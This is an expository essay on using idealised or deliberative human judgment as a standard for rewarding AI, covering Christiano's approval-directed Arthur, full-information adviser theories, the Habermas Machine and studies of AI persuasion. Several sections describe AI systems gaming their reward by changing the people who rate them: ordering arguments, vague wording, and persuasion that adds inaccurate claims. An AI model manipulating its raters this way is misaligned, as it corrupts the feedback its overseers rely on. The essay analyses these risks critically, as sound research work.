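In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more modest use of idealised judgment, which he called approval-directed behaviour. In his example, an AI agent called Arthur works for a person called Hugh. For each available action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate it after long consideration, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Hugh's understanding limits what Arthur can do. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would consider good, even if there are better ones. Christiano's remedy was to improve the agent and its overseer together, in small steps that the current overseer approves. Hugh judges under ordinary conditions, such as after a few hours of thought at his desk. Christiano worried that much longer reflection might change Hugh's priorities in surprising ways.

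The design removes one incentive to influence the rater. Suppose that action X would put Hugh in a generous mood and raise all his ratings by 0.2, but that he always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X:

| | Hugh's rating of X | Hugh's rating of Y |
|---|---|---|
| If Arthur does X | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| If Arthur does Y | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A system that maximises the rating it receives will do X, because it then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6. Arthur does Y, because he compares the ratings of the two actions in the same situation, and Y is rated higher in both rows.

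However, Arthur can still choose an action that Hugh would mistakenly rate highly. Hugh must also use the rating scale carefully. Suppose he gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, and Arthur is driving towards a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing. If Arthur thinks Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, the detour has the higher expected rating, 0.995 against 0.99.

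### One judge for many lives

An ideal adviser to the nurse considering a software course would have to know what each career would be like for her. Descriptions are not enough, because much of what matters is how a life feels to the person living it. David Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that this makes the full-information approach unworkable. His example is Amish life as it feels to someone who has never known anything else. To have that experience, an adviser would need to have no memory of life in a modern city, and so could not compare the two.

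The adviser might live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But the adviser would then view every life through one set of attitudes, and would need some way to decide among the verdicts reached along the way. Rosati, who gave "Ideal Advisor" theories their name, adds in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that what a person can appreciate depends on their character. A patient person and a restless one learn different things from ten years in a quiet village, and nobody can be both at once.

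Some defenders of CEV replace the single adviser with a parliament. Each member is a version of the person who knows one kind of life well, and the members vote and bargain. No member has to hold incompatible experiences, but the result depends on who has a seat and how they vote.

Developers can also aim for less. Yudkowsky and Christiano needed a procedure that would guide a machine better than people's present opinions do, and such a procedure can work despite gaps that would ruin a definition of value. To catch a misleading chatbot, it is usually enough to ask what the nurse would say if she knew the true employment figures, which she can learn without living two lives.

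### Advice from a stranger

Even if one mind could know everything, a person might have little reason to obey that idealised version of themselves. Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Asked to choose between a field of happy puppies and an intricate arrangement of light and tiny mirrors, this version insists on the mirrors and can't explain why. Carlsmith would come to agree if he went through the same process, but he doubts that this settles what he should want now.

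*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on an online forum, compares a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether the switching cells in a grid will ever all turn off. The computer scientist knows far more, but it would be strange to ask them what the hunter-gatherer should hope for.

Rosati's point about character makes the problem harder, because information would change the adviser's personality as well as their opinions. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations idealisation removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Someone who can never run out of time may not understand why an ordinary person treasures an afternoon. Sobel also suggested that a sufficiently perfect adviser might see an ordinary human life as people now see severe brain damage, and conclude the actual person would be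 better off dead.

Railton's version helps a little, since the adviser says what the actual person should want instead of pursuing its own tastes. But Sobel's adviser also gives advice, and the advice is terrible. Yudkowsky's discount for distance and Christiano's few hours at a desk give more protection because they keep the judge recognisable, but a recognisable judge also keeps more of the rater's mistakes. A developer who wants the idealised judgment to correct more of those mistakes has to use a stranger judge, whose authority people are less likely to accept.

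### Enoch and the watch

People improve the conditions of a judgment when they want it to be accurate. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, illustrates this with a watch. The time does not depend on the watch, so its owner has a reason to keep the batteries charged. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would always be correct, and charging the batteries could not make it more accurate.

David Enoch asks what justifies idealising judgment in theories of value. If approval tracks an independent quality, there is an obvious reason to want informed, calm raters. People who think that approval creates the quality don't have this reason, yet they build most theories of idealised judgment.

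Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, argues that subjectivists can explain why informed attitudes should count for more. In his example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. Information ensures that her attitude is towards the marriage she would actually get, not an imaginary one, but it doesn't make her better at detecting some independent value. Enoch does not accept this answer, and in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* he again asks why such theories privilege some responses over others.

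Another defence compares value with colour. Even if being red is only a matter of how things look to people, it makes sense to say that they should look in daylight. But people agree on daylight because they share a practice of checking colours in it, and there is no comparable agreement about the right conditions for judging a career. The philosopher Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked that idealisation can play very different roles in such a theory.

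Applied to ratings, Sobel's answer covers raters' false beliefs, such as a mistaken belief about who wrote the poem, but it doesn't justify requiring raters to have a trained ear. A developer who says that trained readers hear the metre better has switched to the view that approval is only evidence of quality.

Loeb (1995) raises a related problem for Brandt and Railton. Their theories rely on the desires that information would cause a person to have, but information can cause a desire without giving a reason for it. Suppose a patient who needs an operation watches a vivid, accurate film of a surgeon performing it. She may be too disgusted to go ahead, and if so, the information has changed her desire without improving it.

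### Which ideal self?

"Full information" also leaves open how the person receives the information. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), David Velleman objected that people can represent the same facts in many ways, such as in words or pictures, and that different representations can produce different desires. Brandt's requirement that the information be vivid does not determine which representation to use.

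Carlsmith looks for something that could select the right procedure. The facts alone can't do it, because even a fully informed person has to decide how to balance intuitions against principles. The person's actual views about how to reflect may not settle it either, because people are often as divided about those as about everything else. And if a person's current choice of procedure always wins, they can't discover that it was a bad one.

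The remaining candidate is the procedure that an idealised version of the person would choose. This is circular, like asking a group to choose its voting system by using the best voting system. One can require that people who have gone through a procedure approve of it, but this is too easy to satisfy, because successfully brainwashed people will also approve of their brainwashing.

In one of Carlsmith's examples, an altruist learns that a novel turns most of its readers into egoists and would do the same to him. The novel contains no false statements or errors in logic, and after reading it he would be glad that he had. If his idealised self has read it, he should be an egoist, and if not, he should remain an altruist.

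A person's preferences may also fail to settle, whatever path they take. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who would prefer to be single if they married and to be married if they stayed single. Yudkowsky calls this muddle, and telling the person everything about both lives does not remove it.

### Two arguments in two orders

An invented calculation shows how the order of reflection can decide the result. Place the nurse's view of the software course on a scale from −10, firmly for staying, to +10, firmly for leaving. She starts at 0 and will hear two arguments:

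- **Security:** Other people depend on her income, so she should distrust the appeal of exciting work.
- **Fulfilment:** Decades in work she has outgrown would be a real loss, so she should distrust her fear of change.

Whichever argument she hears first moves her by six points and makes her distrust the other, which then moves her by only two.

If she hears about security first, she goes from 0 to −6 and then to −4. If she hears about fulfilment first, she goes to +6 and then to +4. Rereading the arguments changes neither final view, so both are settled. She has heard the same arguments and knows the same facts in both cases, but she would stay in one and leave in the other.

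Suppose an assistant recommended the course and the actual nurse rated the advice 8. The nurse who heard about security first would give it 3, and the nurse who heard about fulfilment first would give it 8. The actual approval was therefore five points too high by the first standard and exactly right by the second. A developer who put the arguments in alphabetical order would be choosing between these standards without realising it.

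The objection that an ideal reasoner would not be sensitive to order holds for evidence about facts when the reasoner follows Bayes' rule. If a claim starts at odds of 1 to 1, and one piece of evidence triples the odds while another halves them, the result is 3 to 2 in either order. But each of the nurse's arguments is partly about how much weight the other deserves. Giving both arguments their full six points would return her to 0, and so would averaging the two settled views. A score of 0 means indifference, and neither reflective nurse is indifferent.

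Yudkowsky would class the nurse's case as high spread, and he recommends leaving such choices open until people make them. That is sensible for a machine with power over everyone's future, but a developer training a career adviser still has to assign the advice a reward.

### Gaming the idealised judge

Idealised judgment separates the true reward from the measured one, but a system might influence the true one as well, most easily by changing the person from whom the idealisation starts. Nadia's rating stayed at 9 when she learned about the pool only after three months of running, so an assistant can raise its idealised score by changing her before the idealisation starts. Starting from a record of Nadia before she met the assistant would prevent this, but it would hold her to her old preferences, as in the cases of reward lock-in.

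A system that conducts the reflection has more ways to influence the outcome. Ten arguments can appear in 3,628,800 orders, and the system needs to find only one that ends in its favour. It might also search for a book like the egoist novel. Carlsmith considers treating an influence as suspect if it would have worked whatever its content, since such a method could persuade people of anything. But this test would also cast suspicion on people's attachment to their home town, and it would miss dangerous arguments that work only because of their content.

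The system could also exploit errors in the estimate of idealised judgment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains why this judgment is hard to estimate from behaviour. A person who always picks tea over coffee may like tea and choose well, or like coffee and choose badly every time. Both explanations fit every choice, and the paper cites a proof that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the absurd one, that the person always chooses badly. An AI that extrapolates from choices must therefore start with assumptions about which choices are mistakes. If those assumptions are wrong, the system will learn to exploit them in training, and developers will have no idealised rater to consult about the errors.

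Developers can reduce the opportunities for gaming by fixing and publishing the procedure before training. It would specify the facts and arguments the idealised rater receives, the time allowed and a rule for drawing the order at random, so the system can't choose the order that suits it. But the developers still choose the facts and arguments, and a random draw would send the nurse to one career or the other by chance. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting procedures might lead to different stable results, each best by its own criterion.

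He also considers appointing a Last Judge, a person who would look at the outcome in advance and say only yes or no. The judge could catch a disaster, but might also reject moral progress, as many Americans in 1800 would have rejected the America of 2000.

Requiring several procedures to agree makes the standard harder to game, because the system would have to distort the result of every one. Carlsmith notes that his possible idealised selves may disagree about a great deal, but hardly any would devote their lives to eating bricks. Similarly, every reasonable procedure would correct an inflated employment figure, whichever argument the nurse heard first. If her rating depended on that figure, the assistant would have hacked the rating according to every procedure. The procedures would give different answers on whether she should value security over interesting work, so a developer who required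 agreement could not accuse the assistant of hacking on that question. The test depends on the choice of procedures, which can all produce the same error if they rely on the same AI's summary of the facts.

Carlsmith stops looking for one authoritative ideal self. He treats the possible versions of himself as advisers he can admire, consult and sometimes refuse. That may be wise for a person, who can go on choosing, but training a model requires someone to turn the advice into a score.

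### Values and roles instead of better preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question a more basic assumption, that preferences are the right thing to satisfy. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values. Reducing preferences to a single score loses much of this content and requires that people can always rank their options.

Suppose the nurse gives her present job 8 for security and 4 for interest, and the software career 4 and 8. She may be unable to say which is better, yet not think they are equally good. If they were exactly equal, a small pay rise in her present job would make it the better option, but she may still be unable to rank them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing such cases with several scores or with ranges, which can leave two options unranked. An idealised nurse could finish reflecting and still be unable to rank them. An assistant that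 moved her from indecision to an enthusiastic 9 would have created a preference that her values did not contain.

They propose that AI systems be held to the norms of their role. A narrow tool would follow standards for its task, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. This gives a different account of what Nadia's assistant did wrong. A good assistant does not hide the pool from someone who asks about other sports, even if an idealised Nadia would later be glad that it did. The norm concerns the assistant's conduct, so the assistant cannot satisfy it by changing Nadia.

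*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Joe Edelman and colleagues, calls for "thick" models of value, which would separate lasting values from passing wants and represent how people's choices depend on one another. It also calls for aligning the institutions around AI systems, since a system that faithfully serves a badly directed company can still do harm. For example, a company focused on engagement could follow its users' clicks perfectly without ever learning what they care about.

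Richer descriptions make some hacks easier to recognise, but leave open who has the authority to write those descriptions. Critics and casual readers may disagree about what makes a good literary assistant, and patients and insurers may disagree about what makes a good health adviser. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its standards. This replaces the judgment of one idealised person with an agreement among actual people.

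## A group's agreement as the standard: an AI mediator

Nobody can consult an idealised rater, but real people can write down their reasons, hear objections and reconsider, a process political theorists call deliberation. If deliberation improves judgment, the agreement a group reaches afterwards might substitute for reflective judgment.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system that uses language models to write group statements on contested policy questions and selects the ones it predicts the group will endorse. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The raters are the members of the group, and their endorsement is the system's stated goal.

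### How the machine writes a statement

1. Up to five people each spend five minutes writing an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They write in private and never talk to one another.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A smaller model, the personalised reward model, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
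4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The members see the winners of several such runs, rank them, and write critiques of the top one.
6. The system drafts and selects revised statements in the same way, using the critiques. The members rank these too, then choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

The researchers trained the reward model on earlier participants' rankings, which they split into pairs and fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula. The system picks one draft out of 16, much like the best-of-N selection that Sharma and colleagues used, but it uses a simulated election instead of a single score. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that this election contributed more to winning endorsement than any other part of the system.

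The voting rule, the Schulze method, gives each member's ranking equal weight. A draft that would beat every other draft in a head-to-head vote wins, and near-identical drafts cannot split the vote.

### The comparison with human mediators

The studies involved 5,734 adults in the UK. To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 participants in 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. These mediators had some training and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they were not professionals.

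Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human one 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants endorsed them more strongly even when the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found them clearer and more informative than the human statements, but no fairer as summaries and no better at including the minority view.

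In the main experiments, 1,692 people in 349 groups chose the revised statement over the initial one in 64 to 68% of cases. They might have preferred the revision only because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the revised statements came from a version of the machine that never received those critiques. Groups ranked the statements that used their critiques higher, so the content of the critiques mattered.

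### How participants' own positions moved

Participants also rated their position on each question before and after the discussions. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points and a three-to-two split scores 20. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five usually moves the score by 40 points, so the rise equals roughly one person, on net, changing sides in every five discussions. In the first of three main cohorts, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

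Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change. The comparison is imperfect because they also skipped the critiques. However, an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, and those rounds had no critiques either. A well-liked group statement therefore seems to bring people's views closer together whether a person or a machine writes it.

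The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. Over three weekly sessions, every group discussed the same nine questions, and the researchers found some evidence that views shifted consistently on five of them. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no clear link between these shifts and any lean in the machine's statements. They measured positions straight after the discussions, so the results don't show whether the changes lasted.

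### What happened to minority views

To test whether the statements ignored dissenters, the researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They placed the texts on a line from "disagree" to "agree" and calculated how much weight the minority's opinions had in each group statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques moved the statements towards the dissenters' views.

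The participants moved the other way, toward the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of the discussions that began with disagreement, and the minority grew in 20 to 26%. Perhaps dissenters found the majority's position easier to accept once the statement recorded their objections. A more suspicious reading is that some dissenters gave the majority their votes and got some of the wording in return. This measure can't show which reading is right, because a text's place on the line doesn't show whether the dissenters' reasons survived in it.

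### Reflection or assent

The researchers trained the AI mediator only to write statements that people would endorse, but it also changed what people thought. Whether the resulting agreement can substitute for reflective judgment depends on what caused the change.

| Possible cause | What the agreement would then be | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New information | Better informed | Participants often said they had learned about the issue, but they had no briefing and no experts |
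| Hearing critics | Better tested | Groups preferred revisions that used their critiques |
| Fair weighting | More representative | The minority's weight matched or exceeded its share of the group |
| Vague wording | Gamed | Outside raters found the statements clearer than human ones |
| Social pressure | Gamed | People wrote in private and almost never reported unwanted pressure, but they moved towards the majority more often than away from it |
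| Framing chosen for assent | Gamed | Selecting drafts by predicted endorsement did most to raise actual endorsement, but that could reflect either better synthesis or more agreeable phrasing |

The case that the mediator gives participants better information is weak. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine does not inform participants but looks for common ground among them, on the assumption that they are already informed. If all five members believe the same false crime statistic, the group statement may repeat it and everyone may endorse it.

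The effect of framing is harder to judge. Agreement rose after people read the group statements but not after they read the raw opinions. A good synthesis may have shown them reasons they had overlooked in five separate paragraphs, or the system may have picked whichever of 16 wordings made the same reasons easiest to accept. Comparing the system with the human mediators doesn't resolve this, because their bonus also rewarded them for winning endorsement. A better test would show some groups the statement with the highest predicted endorsement and others an equally clear summary that opens with the strongest objection, then compare their views a month later.

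Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, and may also have endorsed them partly because they trusted it. In a 2025 letter to *Science*, summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that people may have trusted the system because they misunderstood its design and thought it objective. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments made a similar mistake about agreeable chatbots. Researchers could test this explanation by telling participants how the machine selects its drafts and then asking again whether they endorse the statements.

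Tessler and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that people who use the AI mediator repeatedly may also learn to misstate their opinions to move the group statement closer to what they want.

### A fair wage in two wordings

Suppose ten people discuss the minimum wage, and the machine offers two statements:

- **Vague:** "The minimum wage should be fair to workers and affordable for employers." Nine of the ten endorse it.
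- **Specific:** "Raise the minimum wage by £1 an hour, even if some small firms hire fewer people." Six of the ten endorse it.

The vague statement gets 90% endorsement and the specific one gets 60%. But when someone proposes a £1 rise that will eliminate some jobs, five of the ten think the vague statement supports the rise and five think it doesn't. All ten agree that the specific statement supports it, including the four who reject that statement. The vague statement won more endorsement by leaving out the choice between pay and jobs, so the group still doesn't know whether to support the rise.

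*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a score. Raters judge whether a policy permits each of several concrete cases. If a share x of them say "yes" to a case, the disagreement about that case is 4x(1 − x), and the policy's score is the average over all cases. On the wage proposal, the vague statement scores 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, the maximum, and the specific statement scores 0.

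The winning statement also depends on how the group votes. If all six supporters of the specific statement prefer it to the vague one, it wins the head-to-head vote by six to four, and the Schulze method selects it despite its lower endorsement. If two of the six would accept the £1 rise but feel safer with the vague wording, the vague statement wins by six to four. Ranking therefore gives some protection against empty wording, which a count of endorsements would not, as long as the supporters of a clear policy prefer it to a vague one.

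Dong and colleagues used simulated raters to score about 70 of the machine's statements on each of eight topics. Vaguer statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones, while the amount of disagreement hardly changed. In four public consultations on Pol.is, a platform where people vote on one another's proposals, vaguer proposals did not reliably attract more support from both opposing camps.

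This is limited evidence against the simplest charge of gaming. The simulated raters' scores correlated only moderately with people's (0.48) on the one set of policies where the researchers compared them, and the data include only statements that the machine selected to show. Tessler and colleagues also warn that maximising endorsement in larger groups might produce "short, bland statements". They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten and merging the tables' statements in stages, so that people can inspect the result at each stage.

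If the ten people have to set a wage, the vague statement doesn't help them do it, and its 90% endorsement is a hacked score. If they only want to list the values they share before they start bargaining, the statement works but isn't very useful. A better one would be "We agree that pay should keep up with prices. We disagree about whether a larger rise is worth losing some jobs." It might also get nine endorsements, and it shows the group what they still have to decide.

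Other designers try to prevent empty agreement directly. *Agora* (2026) describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus. The tool scores a statement's quality separately from its support, and the paper gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of high support and low quality. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) instructs its language model to take one clear stance in great detail and sets a minimum length.

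### Objections to agreement as the goal

Habermas rejected the use of his name. He told the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in April 2025 that the researchers had misunderstood his theory, according to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025). Google DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use his name for any future project.

Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions the kind of agreement that a consensus generator produces. According to the summary in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never held that deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the design overvalues agreement and reduces people to writing and rating opinions alone. A member can criticise the group statement but cannot ask another member to defend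 a claim.

These critics can accept that people sincerely endorsed the statements and still deny that endorsement measures good deliberation. The researchers partly answer this by writing that people may endorse a statement as the outcome of a fair process without sharing every view in it, and that private writing protects quieter members from dominant ones. They also say that the machine's statements should inform further discussion and not become binding policy.

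No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison with human mediators, and later projects have mostly reanalysed the data or built related tools. *Habermolt* (2026) goes furthest by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, to save participants the time they still spend reading and writing. Such a system might predict what people would endorse, but they would not have reconsidered anything themselves, which is the main reason for treating deliberation as a stand-in for reflection.

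### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to measure considered opinion without rewarding agreement. Organisers gather a representative sample, give participants balanced briefing materials, hold moderated small-group discussions, and ask for their views before and after. Nobody has to write a joint statement. In the wage example, support for the £1 rise might fall from six people to five. The group would be more divided, but the poll would still have succeeded if the five had a better understanding of the likely job losses.

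This procedure doesn't select wording for its popularity, so vague language has no advantage. The organisers can still influence the result through the framing in the questions and briefing materials they choose.

AI can also assist a discussion without aiming at agreement. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), one person in each political conversation had an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and neither person's policy positions changed. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026), some participants thought through an issue with a non-directive chatbot before joining a group. Across 391 groups and 1,173 people, those discussions scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on an index of deliberative quality than discussions without the chatbot,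 with the largest gains where members disagreed. The index includes how well people justify their arguments and whether they respect counterarguments. If developers trained a chatbot to raise that index, it might learn to coach people in phrases that score as respectful even if they had not listened.

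## An AI that argues people into new moral views

The AI mediator changed people's opinions although it only wrote statements for them to endorse. Other chatbots argue directly for a view, which may be a moral one. Suppose a company asks 100 raters to score a chatbot's answers to ethical questions. One answer, that eating meat is wrong, gets an average of 3 out of 10. Over the next month, the raters discuss the question with the chatbot, which argues well. They then score the same answer again, and the average rises to 7.

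The answer has not changed, so the four extra points come from a change in the raters. They may have made moral progress, the model may have gamed its reward, or both may have happened.

To separate these possibilities, suppose that in every version the chatbot states the same true facts about farms and about animals' capacity to suffer. Only the argument and the training vary. In the good argument, the chatbot starts from something the raters already believe, that it is wrong to hurt a dog for a tastier meal. It then asks what makes a pig different and presents the best replies. In the bad argument, it says that slaveholders ate meat, so people who defend meat think like slaveholders. The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow.

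| | Training ignores whether raters come to agree | Training rewards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Good argument | Possibly progress, no gaming | Possibly progress, possibly gaming too |
| Bad argument | A mistake in reasoning, no gaming | Gaming |

When a model trained to win agreement persuades raters with a good argument, it is hard to say whether it has gamed the ratings. If the company wanted the ratings to record views the raters already held, the model gamed the ratings, even if the raters are now wiser. If the company wanted to reward good answers, and this answer was good all along, the raters have only stopped underrating it.

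### Political, moral and factual persuasion

The largest experiments concern political opinions, which mix facts and values. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with language models that tried to persuade them of a set position. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

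The researchers also trained for persuasion directly. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change the person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. With two of Meta's open models, this method moved opinions a further 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. With commercial models, the gain in persuasion averaged only about 0.6 points.

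Models persuaded people mostly by offering more information. With the most persuasive combination of settings, the AI made 22 checkable claims per conversation, and about 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods themselves did not seem to help. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

Skilled humans do not keep up with this flow of claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI moved opinions on UK policies 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who began opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. But when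 the researchers limited the AI to human-length messages at human typing speed, it did no better than coached debaters.

We can't assume these results apply to moral views. The same researchers tested a moral action, giving to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised donations from a £1 bonus by about 21 pence, and canvassers raised them by about 7 pence, but a person can give more without changing their mind about what is right.

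Experiments on moral judgment mostly test short pieces of advice. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) showed people advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five. ChatGPT had given both answers when the question was worded differently. The advice influenced people even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) found that ChatGPT's advice influenced people about as much as an expert's, though less so for decisions based on negative emotions.

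People may also see AI as a moral expert. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column. These ratings are a form of approval, so they don't show that the advice was better.

They also don't show that good arguments change people's minds. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway tram that will otherwise kill five others. When ChatGPT's advice came with an argument, 70% of those advised to push approved of pushing, compared with 27% of those advised against it. Without an argument, the figures were 77% and 23%, not significantly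 different from the results with one.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested AI advice on everyday choices between self-interest and helping others. Recommendations with good reasons persuaded people no more than recommendations without reasons, while absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), by contrast, recommendations with reasoning influenced people more than unexplained ones.

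The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the chatbot's good argument changed the raters' minds about meat. The company could check by giving a second group only the verdict, repeated over the month. If that group's scores also rose to 7, the first group probably deferred to the chatbot.

### When facts do the work

Conspiracy theories are different because people can check their claims. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to each person's evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* pointed out that most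 participants still believed their theory afterwards.

*Science* later published an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* attributes the concern to inconsistent screening of participants and an error in merging the data. The researchers report that the corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and size. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

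If accurate evidence leads someone to doubt that the moon landing was faked, and they then rate the AI's answer higher, their new rating fits the facts better than their old one. No comparable evidence can settle whether a pig's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating bacon. The raters in the story knew the same facts in every version, but the weight they gave those facts changed.

### Whether the new view is better

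A moral realist thinks moral claims can be true whether or not anyone believes them, so they would ask whether the new view is truer. If eating meat is wrong, the 3 was a mistake and the 7 corrects it. But the company can't look up the answer, and people can hold true beliefs for poor reasons. Landes and colleagues say it seems odd to think that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor said so. A rater who trusts the chatbot in this way might be right without understanding why.

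A constructivist thinks moral truth depends on what people would accept from their own standpoint after suitable reflection. Suppose two raters both gave the answer a 7 at the end of the month. The first already thought it wrong to hurt animals for pleasure and realises that she can't defend an exception for bacon, so her change survives reflection. The second values his family's farm and its traditions, and after more thought he returns to a 3. The order of the arguments could matter too, as it did for the nurse.

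A sceptic about moral progress sees only that the raters' views have changed, so the sceptic can't complain that the model made their values worse. But the sceptic can still call it gaming if the chatbot lied, or if the company wanted to know what its raters thought and instead paid for a model that changed their views.

In *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson looks for signs of moral progress that people can recognise without first agreeing on a moral theory. She argues that a change in opinion is more likely to be progress if it came about by correcting a known fault in people's earlier thinking, such as a bias towards their own interests. Her main case is Britain's abolition of slavery. She doubts that moral argument alone could have overcome the bias of people who benefited from slavery. Campaigns and resistance by enslaved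 people forced others to take their claims seriously, and emancipation tested predictions about how freed people would live and work.

Most of the raters eat meat, so they have an interest in concluding that eating it is harmless. The comparison between dogs and pigs counters that bias by prompting them to apply their own standard consistently, while the comparison with slaveholders only makes them ashamed to disagree. Anderson's interest in practice also suggests that the raters could give up meat for a while and see whether their health or family meals suffer as they expected.

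Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell distinguish several kinds of moral progress in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). One is to recognise the moral standing of beings that people had wrongly excluded, and another is to stop condemning harmless behaviour. If animals have the standing that the chatbot claims for them, the new view is progress of the first kind. If they don't, the raters have started to condemn something harmless, which is the opposite of the second kind.

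Buchanan and Powell also distinguish moral progress in the strict sense, in which people use or improve their moral capacities, from changes that merely make the world morally better. If the price of meat doubled, fewer animals would suffer, but nobody would have learned anything about right and wrong. The same would be true if the raters gave up meat only because they deferred to the chatbot.

### Could the same method have sold the opposite view?

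The company could recruit new raters and randomly split them into two groups. The chatbot would argue to one group that eating meat is wrong and to the other that it is acceptable, with the same amount of time and kind of training for each. If it persuaded both groups equally well, the raters' changes of mind would not be evidence of which view was better.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on factual beliefs. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued for or against it. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. When the researchers told a standard version of the model to use only accurate arguments, the rise shrank to 4.6 points, while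 the fall was still 11.0.

The bridge dilemma gives a similar result for moral judgments. Advice to push and advice not to push led to very different levels of approval. In the political experiments, the models argued for both left-wing and right-wing positions, but the main results are averages over many issues and don't compare how easily the AI could persuade people of each position and its opposite.

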